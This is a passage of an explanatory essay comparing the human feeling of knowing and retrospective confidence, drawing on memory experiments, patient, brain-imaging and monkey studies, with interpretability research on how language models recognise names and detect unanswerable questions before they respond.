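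An invented example shows how the same way of judging can succeed or fail. Suppose that a person's rating depends only on the number of fragments, while their chance of recognising the answer depends on which fragments are right:

feeling of knowing = 10 + 15 × (right + wrong)

chance of recognising, in % = 40 + 15 × right − 10 × wrong

| Kind of question | Right fragments | Wrong fragments | Feeling of knowing | Chance of recognising |
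|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4 | 1 | 85 | 90% |
| Ordinary | 2 | 0 | 40 | 70% |
| Ordinary | 0 | 0 | 10 | 40% |
| Deceptive | 1 | 4 | 85 | 15% |
| Deceptive | 0 | 2 | 40 | 20% |
| Deceptive | 0 | 0 | 10 | 40% |

A stronger feeling of knowing goes with a better chance of recognising the answer on the ordinary questions, but a worse chance on the deceptive ones, which mostly bring up wrong fragments. If a test contained equal numbers of all six kinds of question, the average chances at ratings of 85, 40 and 10 would be 52.5%, 45% and 40%. The feeling would look almost useless, even though the person had judged every question in the same way. So how well people seem to know their own memories depends partly on which questions the experimenter chooses.

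Real questions can reverse the relationship too. Koriat (1995), in *Dissociating knowing and the feeling of knowing*, sorted general-knowledge questions by how many people gave any answer, right or wrong. People who could not answer a question had a stronger feeling of knowing if many others had answered it. For deceptive questions, a stronger feeling predicted worse recognition. One such question asked Israeli participants which US state Yale University is in. None of them correctly answered Connecticut, but 42% gave a wrong answer, naming nine different states. Even those who gave no answer had an unduly strong feeling that they knew it.

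The wording of a question can also affect how strongly people feel they know the answer, separately from how much it helps them remember it. Koriat and Lieblich (1977) gave 56 people 62 definitions and asked for the words they defined. The definitions differed in how well they brought the right word to mind and, separately, in how strong a feeling of knowing they produced at first. Koriat and Levy-Sadot report that definitions with redundant information tended to produce too strong a feeling, presumably because the extra words brought more to mind without helping people find the answer.

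The same reversal appears in a task where people have almost nothing to remember. Koriat had American students match pairs of opposites in Thai, Kannada and Yoruba with pairs in English, and rate how sure they were. They were right 58.1% of the time, slightly better than guessing. Accuracy rose from 53.6% for matches they called wild guesses to 66% for those they felt surest about. In a later study, Koriat deliberately included many words that people tended to match wrongly. For those words, students were surer when they were wrong than when they were right. Their confidence apparently depended on how attractive a match seemed, which is a useful guide to accuracy only when the attractive match is usually right.

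### Whether right fragments count for more

Even Koriat's own data don't quite fit the simplest version of the accessibility account, in which people only count fragments. Students who reported four letters gave an average rating of 88.6 when all four were right and 82.0 when some were wrong. Koriat's explanation is that right letters come to mind more easily. In a second experiment, he timed how long 24 students took to start recalling five-letter strings they had learned. Students started sooner when all the letters they reported were right than when they reported the same number with some wrong, and they gave higher ratings when they had started quickly. They could therefore give higher ratings when their letters were right without directly knowing which ones were right.

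These experiments cannot fully establish that the fragments cause the feeling. Koriat did not control how many letters each student remembered, so a student with a strong feeling of knowing might have searched harder and found more. Koriat replies that strong feelings should then go with slow responses, as they do when people search for a long time and find nothing. In his experiment, strong feelings went with fast responses.

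In Koriat's experiment, students rated their feeling of knowing just after reporting the letters, so they could have based the rating on how many letters they had written down. Norman, Blakstad and colleagues (2016), in *The Relationship between Feelings-of-Knowing and Partial Knowledge for General Knowledge Questions*, had people try to answer a question, rate their feeling of knowing, and only then write down up to six related pieces of knowledge. For example, someone asked who plays the main character in *Frasier* might write that the actor is balding or was also in *Cheers*. The analysis covered 25 people and 63 questions.

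People had a stronger feeling of knowing when they had one piece of knowledge, right or wrong, than when they had none. Additional right pieces went with a still stronger feeling, but additional wrong pieces did not. Among questions for which people had written at least one right piece, the correlation between the number of right pieces and the feeling was 0.18. The corresponding correlation for wrong pieces was 0.01. Norman and colleagues suggest that wrong pieces tend to be further from the topic in memory, so they contribute less to the overall feeling. They think the feeling may be stronger with the first wrong piece because people are familiar with the subject of the question.

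Another possible reason is that some of what people wrote down came to mind only after they had rated the feeling. They had 20 seconds to write, and if correct pieces come to mind faster, as in Koriat's experiment, the later pieces would be disproportionately wrong. The number of wrong pieces they wrote down would then be a poor measure of how many they had in mind at the time of the rating.

The feeling predicted recognition only weakly in this study, with an AUROC of 0.55. The AUROC was 0.59 when people had written at least one correct fragment, and 0.51, about chance, when they had written none. The near-chance result fits Koriat's explanation of accuracy well.

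The kind of fragment also seems to matter. In *An analysis of the determinants of the feeling of knowing*, Thomas, Bulevich and Dubois (2012) asked people who could not recall a word what its font colour was and whether it belonged to the same category as its cue. Across three experiments, the amount of information people could report affected the feeling more than its correctness did, though correctness also had an effect when the information concerned meaning. A person can check a fact about an actor against other facts, but has no way to check whether a letter like W belongs to the missing name. Koriat allows for such checks, especially late in a search, but he prefers to call the result a "judgment" of knowing because the person has reasoned their way to it.

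### Familiarity first, then the search

Koriat and Levy-Sadot combined cue familiarity and accessibility into a sequence. Familiarity produces a first feeling, which determines whether the person searches memory. If they do, whatever the search brings up adds to the feeling. If the question is unfamiliar, they hardly search, so how much they could have found has little effect on the feeling. The question about Yale fits this sequence well, because the name was familiar enough to start a search and plenty of US states came to mind. The sequence also resembles the two-stage model of don't-know responses, in which people examine facts in detail only if a first check finds something relevant.

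Koriat and Levy-Sadot tested this with general-knowledge questions that varied in both familiarity and accessibility. Familiarity and accessibility each strengthened the feeling of knowing, but accessibility did so mainly when the question was familiar. They found this pattern again when people delayed their judgement, but not when people judged immediately. This is roughly what we would expect if a search needs time to affect the judgement, although they concluded that accessibility itself may work in more than one way.

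Norman and colleagues mention a 2007 study that proposes a different combination, in which people recognize that they know an answer from the fragments they recover, and that they don't know it from the unfamiliarity of the question. If so, "I know this" and "I don't know this" would be separate judgments rather than opposite ends of one scale, and someone could be good at one and poor at the other.

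Familiarity can also change what people do after they finish searching their memory. In *Cue familiarity and ‘don’t know’ responding in episodic memory tasks* (2013), Hanczakowski, Pasek and colleagues ran seven experiments with the same basic design. Students rated the pleasantness of a long list of words, then studied pairs of unrelated words. Half of the pairs had a cue from that list. At the test, students usually saw the cue and either chose its partner from three words or said they did not know.

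| Measure | Familiar cue | Other cue |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling of knowing, 0–100 (Experiment 1) | 50.8 | 43.0 |
| "Don't know" when choosing (Experiments 1–3) | 29% | 34% |
| Right when made to choose (Experiment 3) | 69% | 68% |
| Retrospective confidence (Experiment 4) | 60.3% | 55.4% |

Familiar cues strengthened students' feeling of knowing, raised their retrospective confidence and made them less likely to say "I don't know", but did not reliably improve their choices when they had to pick an answer. Hanczakowski and colleagues call this an illusion of knowledge. Students answered more often after familiar cues because they felt surer, not because they relaxed their standards. The confidence they needed before answering was about the same for familiar and unfamiliar cues.

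Familiarity might have produced these effects indirectly, by starting a search that turned up more fragments. In the fifth experiment, the team removed the attempt at recall that had come before the choice for half of the pairs. Students still chose "don't know" less often for familiar cues (30%) than for others (37%). This makes the indirect route less likely, though students could still have searched their memories while looking at the three options. In the seventh experiment, the effect was no longer detectable when the cue was hidden at the test (38% and 39%). However, the difference between showing and hiding the cue was not statistically significant.

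The team measured the feeling of knowing in one experiment and confidence in another, with different students, so the results cannot show whether the students whose feeling of knowing rose most would also have gained the most confidence. They do show that a misleading cue can affect judgements made after an answer as well as before it.

### Whether the judgement uses private information

People have evidence about their own memories that others lack, namely the fragments that come to mind when they try to remember something. This is a weaker advantage than direct access to what is stored. If people also have direct access, they should predict whether they will recognize an answer better than an outsider who knows every fragment they found.

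Koriat compared how well recognition was predicted by the students' own ratings and by the number of letters each student reported, which an outsider could count. The letter count did at least as well as the ratings. Its average gamma with recognition was 0.58 in the first experiment, against 0.55 for the ratings, and 0.56 against 0.47 in the second. The ratings also closely followed the count in the first experiment, with a gamma of 0.94 when he divided both into high and low. This is strong evidence against direct access for letter strings, where a person has little other information to use. But a general-knowledge question can bring up memories that a simple count would miss.

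An outsider normally has to judge what a person knows from their behaviour. In *The Feeling of Another Person's Knowing* (Jameson, Nelson and colleagues, 1993), 106 people tried to answer general-knowledge questions and predicted whether they would recognise the answers to the ones they missed. For each person, an observer who had watched the attempts and a judge who knew almost nothing about the person also made predictions. People predicted their own recognition most accurately, followed by the observers and then the judges.

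The observers predicted better than the judges, which shows that part of the evidence is visible to others. Both the observers' predictions and people's own were related to whether the person had given a wrong answer or none, how plausible a wrong answer was, and how long the person had taken before giving up. People still predicted better than their observers, which suggests that they had private information, but fragments they never said aloud could account for the difference.

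Private information can still be less useful than knowing how other people do. In 1986 Nelson, Leonesio, Landwehr and Narens found that people's ratings predicted their recognition less well than the average difficulty of the questions did. The average has an advantage because it draws on the results of many people, whereas a rating is one person's impression of one question. The rating could still add information where a person differs from the average, as a birdwatcher would on questions about wrens. Testing this would require checking whether people's ratings improve a prediction that already takes difficulty into account. The same test would help with a language model, because its confidence might reflect only which questions are hard for everyone.

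## Where feeling of knowing and retrospective confidence come apart in people

A familiar cue raised both the feeling of knowing and retrospective confidence in Hanczakowski and colleagues' experiments, so the two judgements share at least one source of error. They may still depend on different processes. Psychologists test this by looking for dissociations, cases in which one judgement changes or becomes impaired while the other does not. They have looked in patients with brain damage, in brain recordings and in experiments that collect both judgements from the same people.

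### What a dissociation can show

Suppose brain damage makes a patient's feeling of knowing inaccurate but leaves their confidence as accurate as anyone else's. The damage may have impaired a process that only the feeling of knowing depends on. But both judgements might use the same process, and the feeling of knowing might need more of it, just as someone with a weak leg may manage a flat road but not a hill. Or the damage may have impaired both judgements, but the confidence test was too easy to detect it.

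That is a single dissociation. A double dissociation adds another patient with the opposite problem, an accurate feeling of knowing and inaccurate confidence. This rules out the explanation about difficulty. Let *r* be how much of the shared process a patient has left, and assume that having more of it never makes either judgement worse:

accuracy of feeling of knowing = *f*(*r*)

accuracy of confidence = *g*(*r*)

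If Ann and Bob differ only in *r*, and Ann's feeling of knowing is less accurate than Bob's, then she must have less of the process left, and her confidence cannot be more accurate than his. If her confidence is more accurate, the two patients must also differ in something else.

Even so, a double dissociation does not prove that the brain has two monitors. A single monitor could produce both judgements from different information, such as fragments from a memory search before the answer and the ease of answering afterwards. Damage that cut off the fragments would then impair only the feeling of knowing. The argument also assumes that Ann and Bob took the same two tests, but patients in separate studies often take different ones.

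### Patients with frontal damage

Schnyer, Verfaellie and colleagues (2004), in *A role for right medial prefrontal cortex in accurate feeling-of-knowing judgments*, tested 14 patients with frontal lobe damage. The patients accurately judged their attempts at recall, but their feeling of knowing was markedly inaccurate. The researchers linked this inaccuracy to damage in the right medial prefrontal cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobe. Modirrousta and Fellows (2008) studied people with medial prefrontal damage and concluded that this region has a critical and selective role in the feeling of knowing. Pannu and Kaszniak (2005), in *Metamemory experiments in neurological populations*, reviewed research on a wider range of patients, who often show the same combination of poor predictions and accurate retrospective confidence.

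The opposite pattern is rarer. Fleming, Massoni and colleagues (2016), in *Metacognition about the past and future*, cite a study of patients with damage to the lateral (side) parts of the frontal lobes. These patients had inaccurate retrospective confidence but could judge their future performance normally. Together with Schnyer's results, this looks like a double dissociation.

But the two halves of this double dissociation come from different patients in different studies, and the accuracy of the feeling of knowing varies with the material. *Metacognitive domain specificity in feeling-of-knowing but not retrospective confidence* (Mazancieux, Dinze and colleagues, 2020) lists several groups, including people with frontal damage, Alzheimer's disease or schizophrenia, who have an inaccurate feeling of knowing for things they have just learned but a normal one for general knowledge. So a study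 can find the feeling of knowing intact or impaired depending on what it asks people to remember. A convincing double dissociation would need both kinds of patient to take the same tests on the same material.

Damage to memory, without any damage to monitoring, could also explain the single dissociation that Schnyer's team found. If the feeling of knowing depends on the fragments that come to mind, someone who recalls fewer fragments has less to base it on. Retrospective confidence may suffer less. In an unplanned analysis of 92 healthy young adults, Mazancieux's team found that those who recalled more newly learned words also had a more accurate feeling of knowing (a correlation of 0.32) but not more accurate confidence (0.03).

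Research on ageing supports this explanation. Older adults often have a less accurate feeling of knowing for newly learned material than younger adults do. *On the complexity of metacognitive judgments of memory* (Meunier-Duperray, Mazancieux and colleagues, 2025) describes a meta-analysis in which this difference disappeared when researchers compared the older adults who recognised the most with the younger adults who recognised the least. But poor memory cannot be the only cause. In one study, 18 children with autism remembered as much as 18 other children but had a less accurate feeling of knowing for newly learned material.

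### Activity in the healthy brain

Brain scans avoid the problem of damaged memories. In *Neural Correlates of Metamemory*, Chua, Schacter and Sperling (2009) showed 20 people 270 faces with first names, then scanned their brains while they tried to remember the names. For each face, participants said whether they knew the name and, if not, whether they had high or low confidence that they would recognise it. They then chose from three names, and after about two-thirds of these choices they rated their confidence. At other points they rated how pleasant a face was, which also calls for a personal opinion but doesn't require memory. The analysis covered the 13 people who had used each of the main responses often enough.

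Participants chose the right name 50.1% of the time, compared with 33% expected from guessing. Feeling of knowing and confidence predicted success about equally well. Participants were right on 53.7% of the faces they had rated high for feeling of knowing and 42.8% of those they had rated low. For confidence, the figures were 52.0% and 40.4%.

During both judgements, several areas in the parietal and temporal lobes, and part of the cingulate cortex deep between the hemispheres, were more active than when people chose names or rated pleasantness. Visual areas were less active. Chua and colleagues suggest that people making either judgement turn their attention from the picture to their own memory.

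The result was less clear for the medial prefrontal cortex, the region in Schnyer's and Modirrousta's studies. It was more active during both judgements than when people chose a name, but no more active than when they rated a face as pleasant or unpleasant. Its activity in this experiment may therefore have more to do with forming an opinion than with monitoring memory.

Activity in other regions differed between the two judgements. The feeling of knowing was associated with more activity in visual areas, the medial parietal cortex and the hippocampal formation, which is important for memory. Confidence was associated with more activity in only one region, at the front of the left inferior prefrontal cortex. Two further prefrontal regions were more active when the feeling of knowing was high than when it was low, but showed no such difference for confidence.

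These differences could come from remembering instead of monitoring. The experiment had no separate recall stage, so participants were searching for the name while they judged whether they would recognise it. By the time they rated their confidence, they had seen three names and picked one. A memory search would engage the hippocampal formation regardless of which process was monitoring it.

Irak, Soylu and Yavuz (2023), in *Comparing event-related potentials of retrospective and prospective metacognitive judgments*, recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 82 people. Feeling-of-knowing and retrospective confidence judgements produced waves of similar shape but different size. For general knowledge, the feeling of knowing produced the larger wave between 280 and 450 milliseconds after the stimulus. For newly learned material, confidence produced the larger wave between 183 and 294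 milliseconds. Irak and colleagues conclude that the judgements are distinct processes. But since the direction of the difference reversed with the material, neither judgement had a fixed electrical signature, and the type of memory seems to matter at least as much as the type of judgement.

### Whether people who are good at one are good at the other

Irak's team found almost no tendency for people who were good at feeling-of-knowing judgements to be good at retrospective confidence judgements too, with correlations of at most 0.13 between the two. We would expect such a tendency if a single ability lay behind both.

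Fleming and colleagues compared people's confidence before and after a decision, using a task with no memory component. On each of 200 trials, people saw two circles of dots, decided which contained more, and rated their confidence. Before every fifth trial, they also predicted their chance of being right. The difficulty stayed the same throughout, and the researchers paid people more for accurate ratings. In the 39 people they analysed, overconfidence in the predictions correlated with overconfidence in the later ratings (r = 0.43). How well people's predictions separated right from wrong answers was not significantly correlated with how well their later ratings did (r = −0.25).

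The missing correlation means little, because the predictions did no better than chance. People had almost no basis for predicting, since they hadn't yet seen the dots and every trial was equally hard. A measure that contains only noise cannot correlate reliably with anything. The predictions were also more like a quiz contestant's guess about whether they will get the next question right than a feeling of knowing, which concerns a question the person has already heard.

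The experiment is more informative about where each judgement came from. Retrospective confidence depended mainly on the answer just given: it was higher when the answer was quick and when it was right. Predictions depended on how confident people had been over the previous few trials. Fleming's team described this with a simple learning rule:

new prediction = old prediction + α × (latest confidence − old prediction)

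The average α was 0.23, so someone who had predicted a 70% chance of success and then felt 90% sure of an answer would raise their next prediction to about 75%. The rule fitted people's predictions better than a version that used whether their answers had been right, which makes sense because nobody told them whether they were. People therefore based their predictions partly on their confidence in past answers. This could explain why their predictions and their confidence were similarly overconfident, even though people formed them differently.

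A low correlation between the feeling of knowing and retrospective confidence would be weak evidence that they come from separate processes, even if both measures were reliable, because very similar tasks can also give a low correlation. *Domain generality in metacognitive ability* (2025) tested people's metacognition in visual perception, memory and general knowledge, and estimated that different domains share up to 15% to 20% of the variation between people, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.4. The lowest correlation was between two sets of trivia questions, one on nutrition and one on global economics, even though the researchers had matched them for difficulty and appearance.

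Mazancieux's team also tested whether people who accurately judge one kind of memory accurately judge another. Participants studied 40 word pairs and, in a separate task, tried to name the words for 40 definitions. The accuracy of their retrospective confidence on the two tasks correlated at 0.47, close to the 0.41 that Mazancieux, Fleming and colleagues (2020) found with 181 people in *Is There a G Factor for Metacognition?*. For the feeling of knowing, the correlation was 0.22. The team concluded that confidence depends on a general resource, perhaps the ease of answering, while the feeling of knowing depends on different cues for different kinds of memory.

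The evidence for the second half of that conclusion is weak. The 95% interval around the correlation of 0.22 ran from −0.89 to 0.99, which covers nearly every possible value, including 0.47. Based on these data, the feeling of knowing could be just as general as confidence.

Another study suggests instead that the feeling of knowing and confidence depend on the same ability. In it, 329 students at two American universities learned pairs of words and pictures. They made two kinds of judgement while studying the pairs and two more, the feeling of knowing and confidence, when trying to remember them. A statistical model with one ability behind the judgements made during study and another behind those made at retrieval fitted the data better than a model with a single ability. Giving each of the four judgements its own ability did not improve the fit significantly.

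This experiment scored both judgements against the same recognition test, which makes the comparison fairer than most. But using the same materials and rating scale for every judgement can make the judgements look more alike than they are. The models also fit poorly by one standard measure, with an error of about 0.13 when the researchers' guideline was below 0.05.

### Silencing part of a monkey's brain

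Researchers can temporarily silence a brain region in monkeys and compare the animals' judgements with and without it. Kentaro Miyamoto and colleagues did this in macaques that judged whether they had seen an object before and then bet on whether they were right. According to the University of Tokyo's *Neural origins of 'awareness of ignorance'* (2018), brain scans had shown that activity in the frontopolar cortex, at the front of the brain, was related to how well the monkeys judged their confidence about things they had not experienced. The team then injected this region with muscimol, a drug that suppresses nerve cell activity.

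The monkeys could still tell seen objects from unseen ones. Their confidence judgements were still good for seen objects but got worse for unseen ones. So the monkeys could correctly decide that an object was new and yet misjudge how far to trust that decision.

This separates retrospective confidence about seen objects from retrospective confidence about unseen ones. It does not separate the feeling of knowing from confidence, because the monkeys placed every bet after making their decision (Kwok, Cai and Buckley, 2019, *Mnemonic Introspection in Macaques Is Dependent on Superior Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex*). It does fit the 2007 proposal that recognising what one knows and recognising what one doesn't know are separate judgements.

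The result could still be due to difficulty, since absence is often harder to judge than presence, as Mazor's examples of faint targets showed. A general weakening of monitoring might therefore affect judgments of absence first. Other experiments by Miyamoto's group make this explanation less likely. Kwok and colleagues report that the group found two areas further back in the frontal lobe that support confidence about seen objects, one for objects seen recently and another for objects seen longer ago. A single weakened process would not obviously involve different areas for seen and unseen objects.

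In Kwok's own experiment, three macaques with damage to the upper part of the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex remembered locations as well as seven undamaged animals, but their confidence was less closely related to whether they were right. Three macaques with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, above the eyes, had no such problem. The team inferred confidence from response speed rather than bets, counting fast responses as confident and slow ones as unconfident. The damage may therefore have changed the link between speed and accuracy without affecting anything the monkeys felt.

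### Whether the comparison is fair

In people, retrospective confidence is usually more accurate than feeling of knowing, but several features of the standard tests favour it. For example, Hart's method leaves out the answers people could recall, while tests of confidence include them. Suppose a person tries to recall 100 answers, rates their feeling of knowing for each one as high or low, and then takes a recognition test.

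| | Recognised | Not recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Recalled, high feeling of knowing | 40 | 0 |
| Not recalled, high feeling of knowing | 20 | 10 |
| Not recalled, low feeling of knowing | 15 | 15 |

For the 60 answers that the person could not recall:

gamma = (20 × 15 − 10 × 15) / (20 × 15 + 10 × 15) = 0.33.

Including the 40 recalled answers raises the number of recognised items with a high rating from 20 to 60:

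gamma = (60 × 15 − 10 × 15) / (60 × 15 + 10 × 15) = 0.71.

The person's self-knowledge is the same in both calculations. The choice of items also complicates comparisons between patients and healthy people. A patient who recalls fewer items has more left to judge, including some that a healthy person would have recalled and so not had to judge.

Mazancieux and colleagues removed this difference by asking people for a feeling-of-knowing judgment after every attempt at recall, successful or not. Confidence was still more accurate than feeling of knowing. Its efficiency, the ratio of meta-d′ to d′, was higher by 0.51 for word pairs and by 0.71 for definitions, so the choice of items cannot explain the whole gap.

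Researchers also check the two judgements against different tests. Mazancieux's team found that the feeling of knowing was much more closely related to the recall attempt people had just made than to the recognition test it was supposed to predict. With word pairs, each step up the rating scale multiplied the odds of having recalled the word by 5.2, but the odds of recognising it by only 1.45. With definitions, the figures were 2.6 and 1.3. The team suggests that people were largely judging how their search of memory had gone. If so, the feeling of knowing is partly a retrospective judgement of the recall attempt, even though researchers call it a prediction.

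Meunier-Duperray and colleagues found the largest gap between the two judgements in any of these experiments when they gave nearly the same tasks to 240 people aged 19 to 79, most of them online. The efficiency of retrospective confidence was 0.99 for word pairs and 0.86 for definitions, while that of the feeling of knowing was 0.07 and 0.06. This gap may be misleading, because people's feeling of knowing rose steadily with their success at recall and hardly changed with their success at recognition. The instructions had asked, "How confident are you in recognizing the correct answer?", and the researchers suspect that many people, with no experimenter to consult, took this as a question about the answer they had just typed.

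Misread instructions do not fully explain the result. Someone who has recalled a word should nearly always pick it correctly from two options, so even a rating of recall should predict recognition to some degree, as it did in the earlier experiment by Mazancieux's team. Until someone explains why it did not here, the figures of 0.07 and 0.06 are a poor guide to how well people can predict what they will recognise.

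Finally, people who have answered a question have more information than people who are about to answer it. They have seen the options, noticed how long they took to choose and perhaps realised that they made a mistake. Siedlecka, Paulewicz and Wierzchoń (2016), in *But I Was So Sure!*, tried to separate the effect of answering from the effect of seeing more of the question. They gave people 20 seconds to work on an anagram, then briefly showed a word and asked whether it was the solution. The wrong words were close to the right ones, as SENATOR is to TOASTER. Different groups rated their confidence at different points, on a four-point scale. The analysis covered 86 people.

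| Order of events | Change in the odds of being right, per step of confidence |
|---|---|
| Word, answer, rating | × 1.88 |
| Word, rating, answer | × 1.49 |
| Rating, word, answer | × 1.34 |

Confidence was most closely related to accuracy when people rated it after answering. The first two groups in the table had seen the same material when they gave their ratings, so the act of answering may provide useful information. The evidence for this is marginal, because the groups differed significantly only in a one-sided test (*p* = 0.046). Seeing the word before giving a rating made no detectable difference among people who had not yet answered. The later judgement had an advantage even though the experiment avoided the problem of unrecalled items and scored every rating against the same answer. This advantage could come from one monitor that receives more information after an answer or from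 two separate monitors.

To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter would want to collect both judgements on the same question without either influencing the other. This is difficult with people. Meunier-Duperray and colleagues cite evidence that each judgement can affect the other. Keeping the judgements separate is easier with a language model, because the experimenter can ask for each one in a separate run.

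## What language models register about a question before they answer

People are often quicker to say that they don't know something than to give an answer. Their reaction times have no direct counterpart in a language model, whose response time depends mostly on the hardware and on how many tokens it writes. The model passes the text through the same fixed series of layers to produce each token, however hard the question is. A model could still be quick in two ways. A sign that it lacks the answer might appear in an early layer, before the layers that retrieve facts, or the model might write only a few tokens of reasoning before it declines to answer. It could be quick in only the first way if the sign appeared early but the model still wrote a long, useless solution.

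### Recognising a name

The clearest evidence of an early signal comes from questions about people, places and works. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) compared how two versions of Gemma 2, an open model from Google, processed known and unknown names of basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model gave at least two correct facts about it, and as unknown if every fact it gave was wrong.

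The team recorded the model's activity at the last token of each name and split it into features with a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that describes the activity as a combination of a few patterns out of many thousands, some of which have a recognisable meaning. They scored each feature as follows:

separation = share of known names that activate it − share of unknown names that activate it

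Some features responded almost exclusively to known names and others almost exclusively to unknown ones, across all four kinds of name. For example, one responded to "Michael Jordan" and another to "Michael Joordan". In the smaller model, these features distinguished known and unknown names best from about layer 9 onwards. Attention heads, which move information between tokens, carry facts from the name to the point where the answer begins much later, at layers 18 and 20.

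Ferrando and colleagues then changed the strength of the features while asking the chat version of the model 100 questions about unknown names. Strengthening the unknown-name feature in the smaller model made it decline nearly all of them. Preventing the network from producing that feature greatly reduced refusals. Strengthening the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly, but in one example it led the model to make up facts about Wilson Brown, an invented player. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma and in a Llama model.

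The team had found the features in the base model, the version that exists before developers train it to behave as a chatbot. Chat training seems to have connected an existing recognition signal to a new response. Researchers have traced how such a connection works in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a chat model from 2024. When a user asks which sport Michael Batkin plays, it replies that it cannot find a record of him. Outside the chat format, the same model completes "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". In a chat, the steps are roughly these:

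1. The chat format activates features that promote a refusal, whatever the question is about.
2. A name activates "unknown name" features, which strengthen the push to refuse.
3. If the name is familiar, it also activates features for known people and known answers, and these suppress the features from the first two steps.
4. With the refusal suppressed, the model gives the answer that other features are promoting, such as "basketball" for Michael Jordan.

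Interventions support most of this account. When researchers activated the known-answer features for Michael Batkin, the model named an apparently random sport, sometimes chess. When they weakened those features for Michael Jordan, it sometimes replied with a word like "Hypothetical". But activating the unknown-name features did not make it decline the question about Jordan, and the researchers often had to push features far beyond their usual strength. The four steps are probably only part of the mechanism.

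The mechanism can also fail without any intervention. When a user asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. His name had weakly activated the features for known people and known answers, although the model apparently could not recall a paper of his. When researchers suppressed those features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. It declined without any suppression when asked for a paper by a less famous researcher.

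### Familiar names and stored answers

The Karpathy error resembles the cue-familiarity effect Reder and Ritter found, in which people who had practised some of the numbers in a problem thought they knew its answer. In both cases, part of the question is familiar but the answer is missing. Unfamiliarity also seems to cut the search short in models, as it does in people according to Koriat and Levy-Sadot. Strengthening the unknown-name feature in Gemma 2 made the fact-carrying attention heads draw less on the name, even when the model knew the person. A model that refuses by default unless recognition suppresses the refusal is also close to following the simple rule "if it feels unfamiliar, say you don't know", which does not require a self-model in Mazor's sense.

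The comparison is limited because the human experiments separated familiarity from knowledge, while Ferrando and colleagues counted a name as known when the model could give correct facts about it. The features they found could therefore be responding to either familiarity or knowledge. The Karpathy example separates the two, but it is a single case.

*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) measured familiarity on a finer scale, using 1,200 real Polish athletes, writers, musicians and cities, ranked by how often people viewed their Wikipedia pages, and 240 invented names. Brzezinka trained probes on the activity of 12 models at the last token of a question such as "Who is …?", before the models had written anything. In the largest model from each of four families, a probe separated real names from invented ones with an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.93. A classifier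 given only the letters of the name reached 0.79, so part of the signal may come from invented names looking unusual.

The probe's score also rose with popularity in models built or adapted for Polish, with correlations between 0.28 and 0.57, but hardly at all in the multilingual Gemma-4 and Qwen3 families (0.11 at most). In the two adapted models that could be compared with their original versions, further training on Polish text had raised the correlation from 0.10 to 0.28 and from 0.19 to 0.36. This looks like the effect of exposure on familiarity, although the extra text would also have taught the models facts about these people.

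Familiarity was a useful guide to what the models knew, as it usually is in people. Bielik-11B, the Polish model with the strongest link between familiarity score and popularity, correctly answered 6% of questions about the least popular tenth of names and 68% of those about the most popular tenth. Its familiarity score separated the names it mostly got wrong from those it mostly got right with an AUROC of 0.76.

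Brzezinka also tested whether familiarity could control refusals, using Gemma-4-12B and three groups of 42 athletes. Pushing one layer's activity away from familiarity raised refusals about well-known athletes from 24% to 100%. Pushing it toward familiarity lowered refusals about obscure and invented athletes from 73% to zero, and the model wrote fluent biographies of them instead. Random pushes of the same size never caused a refusal and often turned the output into nonsense. Because the push continued while the model wrote its answer, the experiment shows that this pattern of activity can control refusals, but not that it normally does so when the model reads the question.

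The largest models in the other three families each gave 1,600 answers and never declined, although 400 of those answers were about invented names. Gemma-4-12B declined 52% to 64% of questions about real people, depending on their profession, but only 3% of questions about cities. Brzezinka interprets this as a policy of caution about biographies, added to the familiarity signal. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) reports a similar split between models. When asked about little-known people, some often declined, while others always produced a confident biography. The default refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku is therefore not a general property of language models, though a familiarity signal may be.

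Whether a model makes up an answer also depends on what the question asks about the name. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) tested four models on 15 kinds of fact about invented subjects, so the only right response was to decline. The models made up answers more often when the relation between subject and fact was close to linear, meaning that one fixed calculation roughly converts the model's representation of any subject into its representation of the answer. The correlation ranged from 0.58 to 0.84 across the four models. A calculation that works for any subject will also produce something for an invented one. This is more like accessibility than cue familiarity, because the error depends on how easily the model can produce a plausible answer.

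The biggest difference between these recognition features and a human feeling of knowing may be that people can report the feeling. When Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2, "Are you sure you know the player …?", the model leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names. Changing the recognition features shifted this response in the expected direction, but only slightly. In the smaller model, the same features strongly affected whether it answered questions but had only a small effect on what it wrote about its own knowledge.

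Ferrando and colleagues also found a signal other than recognition that is present before an answer. Among questions that another Gemma model did answer, this feature separated upcoming right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, the feature responded to passages about missing information, such as a news report of a fire whose cause was still under investigation. The model may be applying a general concept of the unknown to its own case.

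### Traces of unanswerable questions

Einstein won only one Nobel Prize, so the question "When did Einstein win his second Nobel Prize?" has a false premise. In a model like Claude 3.5 Haiku, the familiar name would tend to suppress a refusal, much as familiar material misleads people who are asked how many animals of each kind Moses, rather than Noah, took on the Ark. To decline such questions, a model needs a signal about the whole question.

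Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*, tested three models of the time for an internal signal that a question was unanswerable. They gave each model a passage and a question that the passage might or might not answer. Questions the passage didn't answer counted as unanswerable, though some might have been answerable from an encyclopedia. The team compared the models' responses with the results of probes that read the last layer at the first token of the response. They did this with ordinary instructions and again with an added hint about what to write if the question was unanswerable.

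The table gives results for Flan-T5, an 11-billion-parameter model. The F1 score runs from 0 to 100 and is high only if a method finds most of the unanswerable questions with few false alarms.

| Test | Responses, no hint | Responses, hint | Probe, no hint | Probe, hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 37.3 | 91.5 | 89.9 | 89.4 |
| Natural Questions | 5.7 | 85.6 | 86.1 | 86.2 |
| MuSiQue | 8.2 | 74.7 | 77.5 | 77.3 |

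The hint greatly changed the model's responses but barely changed the probe's results. With or without the hint, the model had apparently registered that the questions were unanswerable, and the hint made it act on that information.

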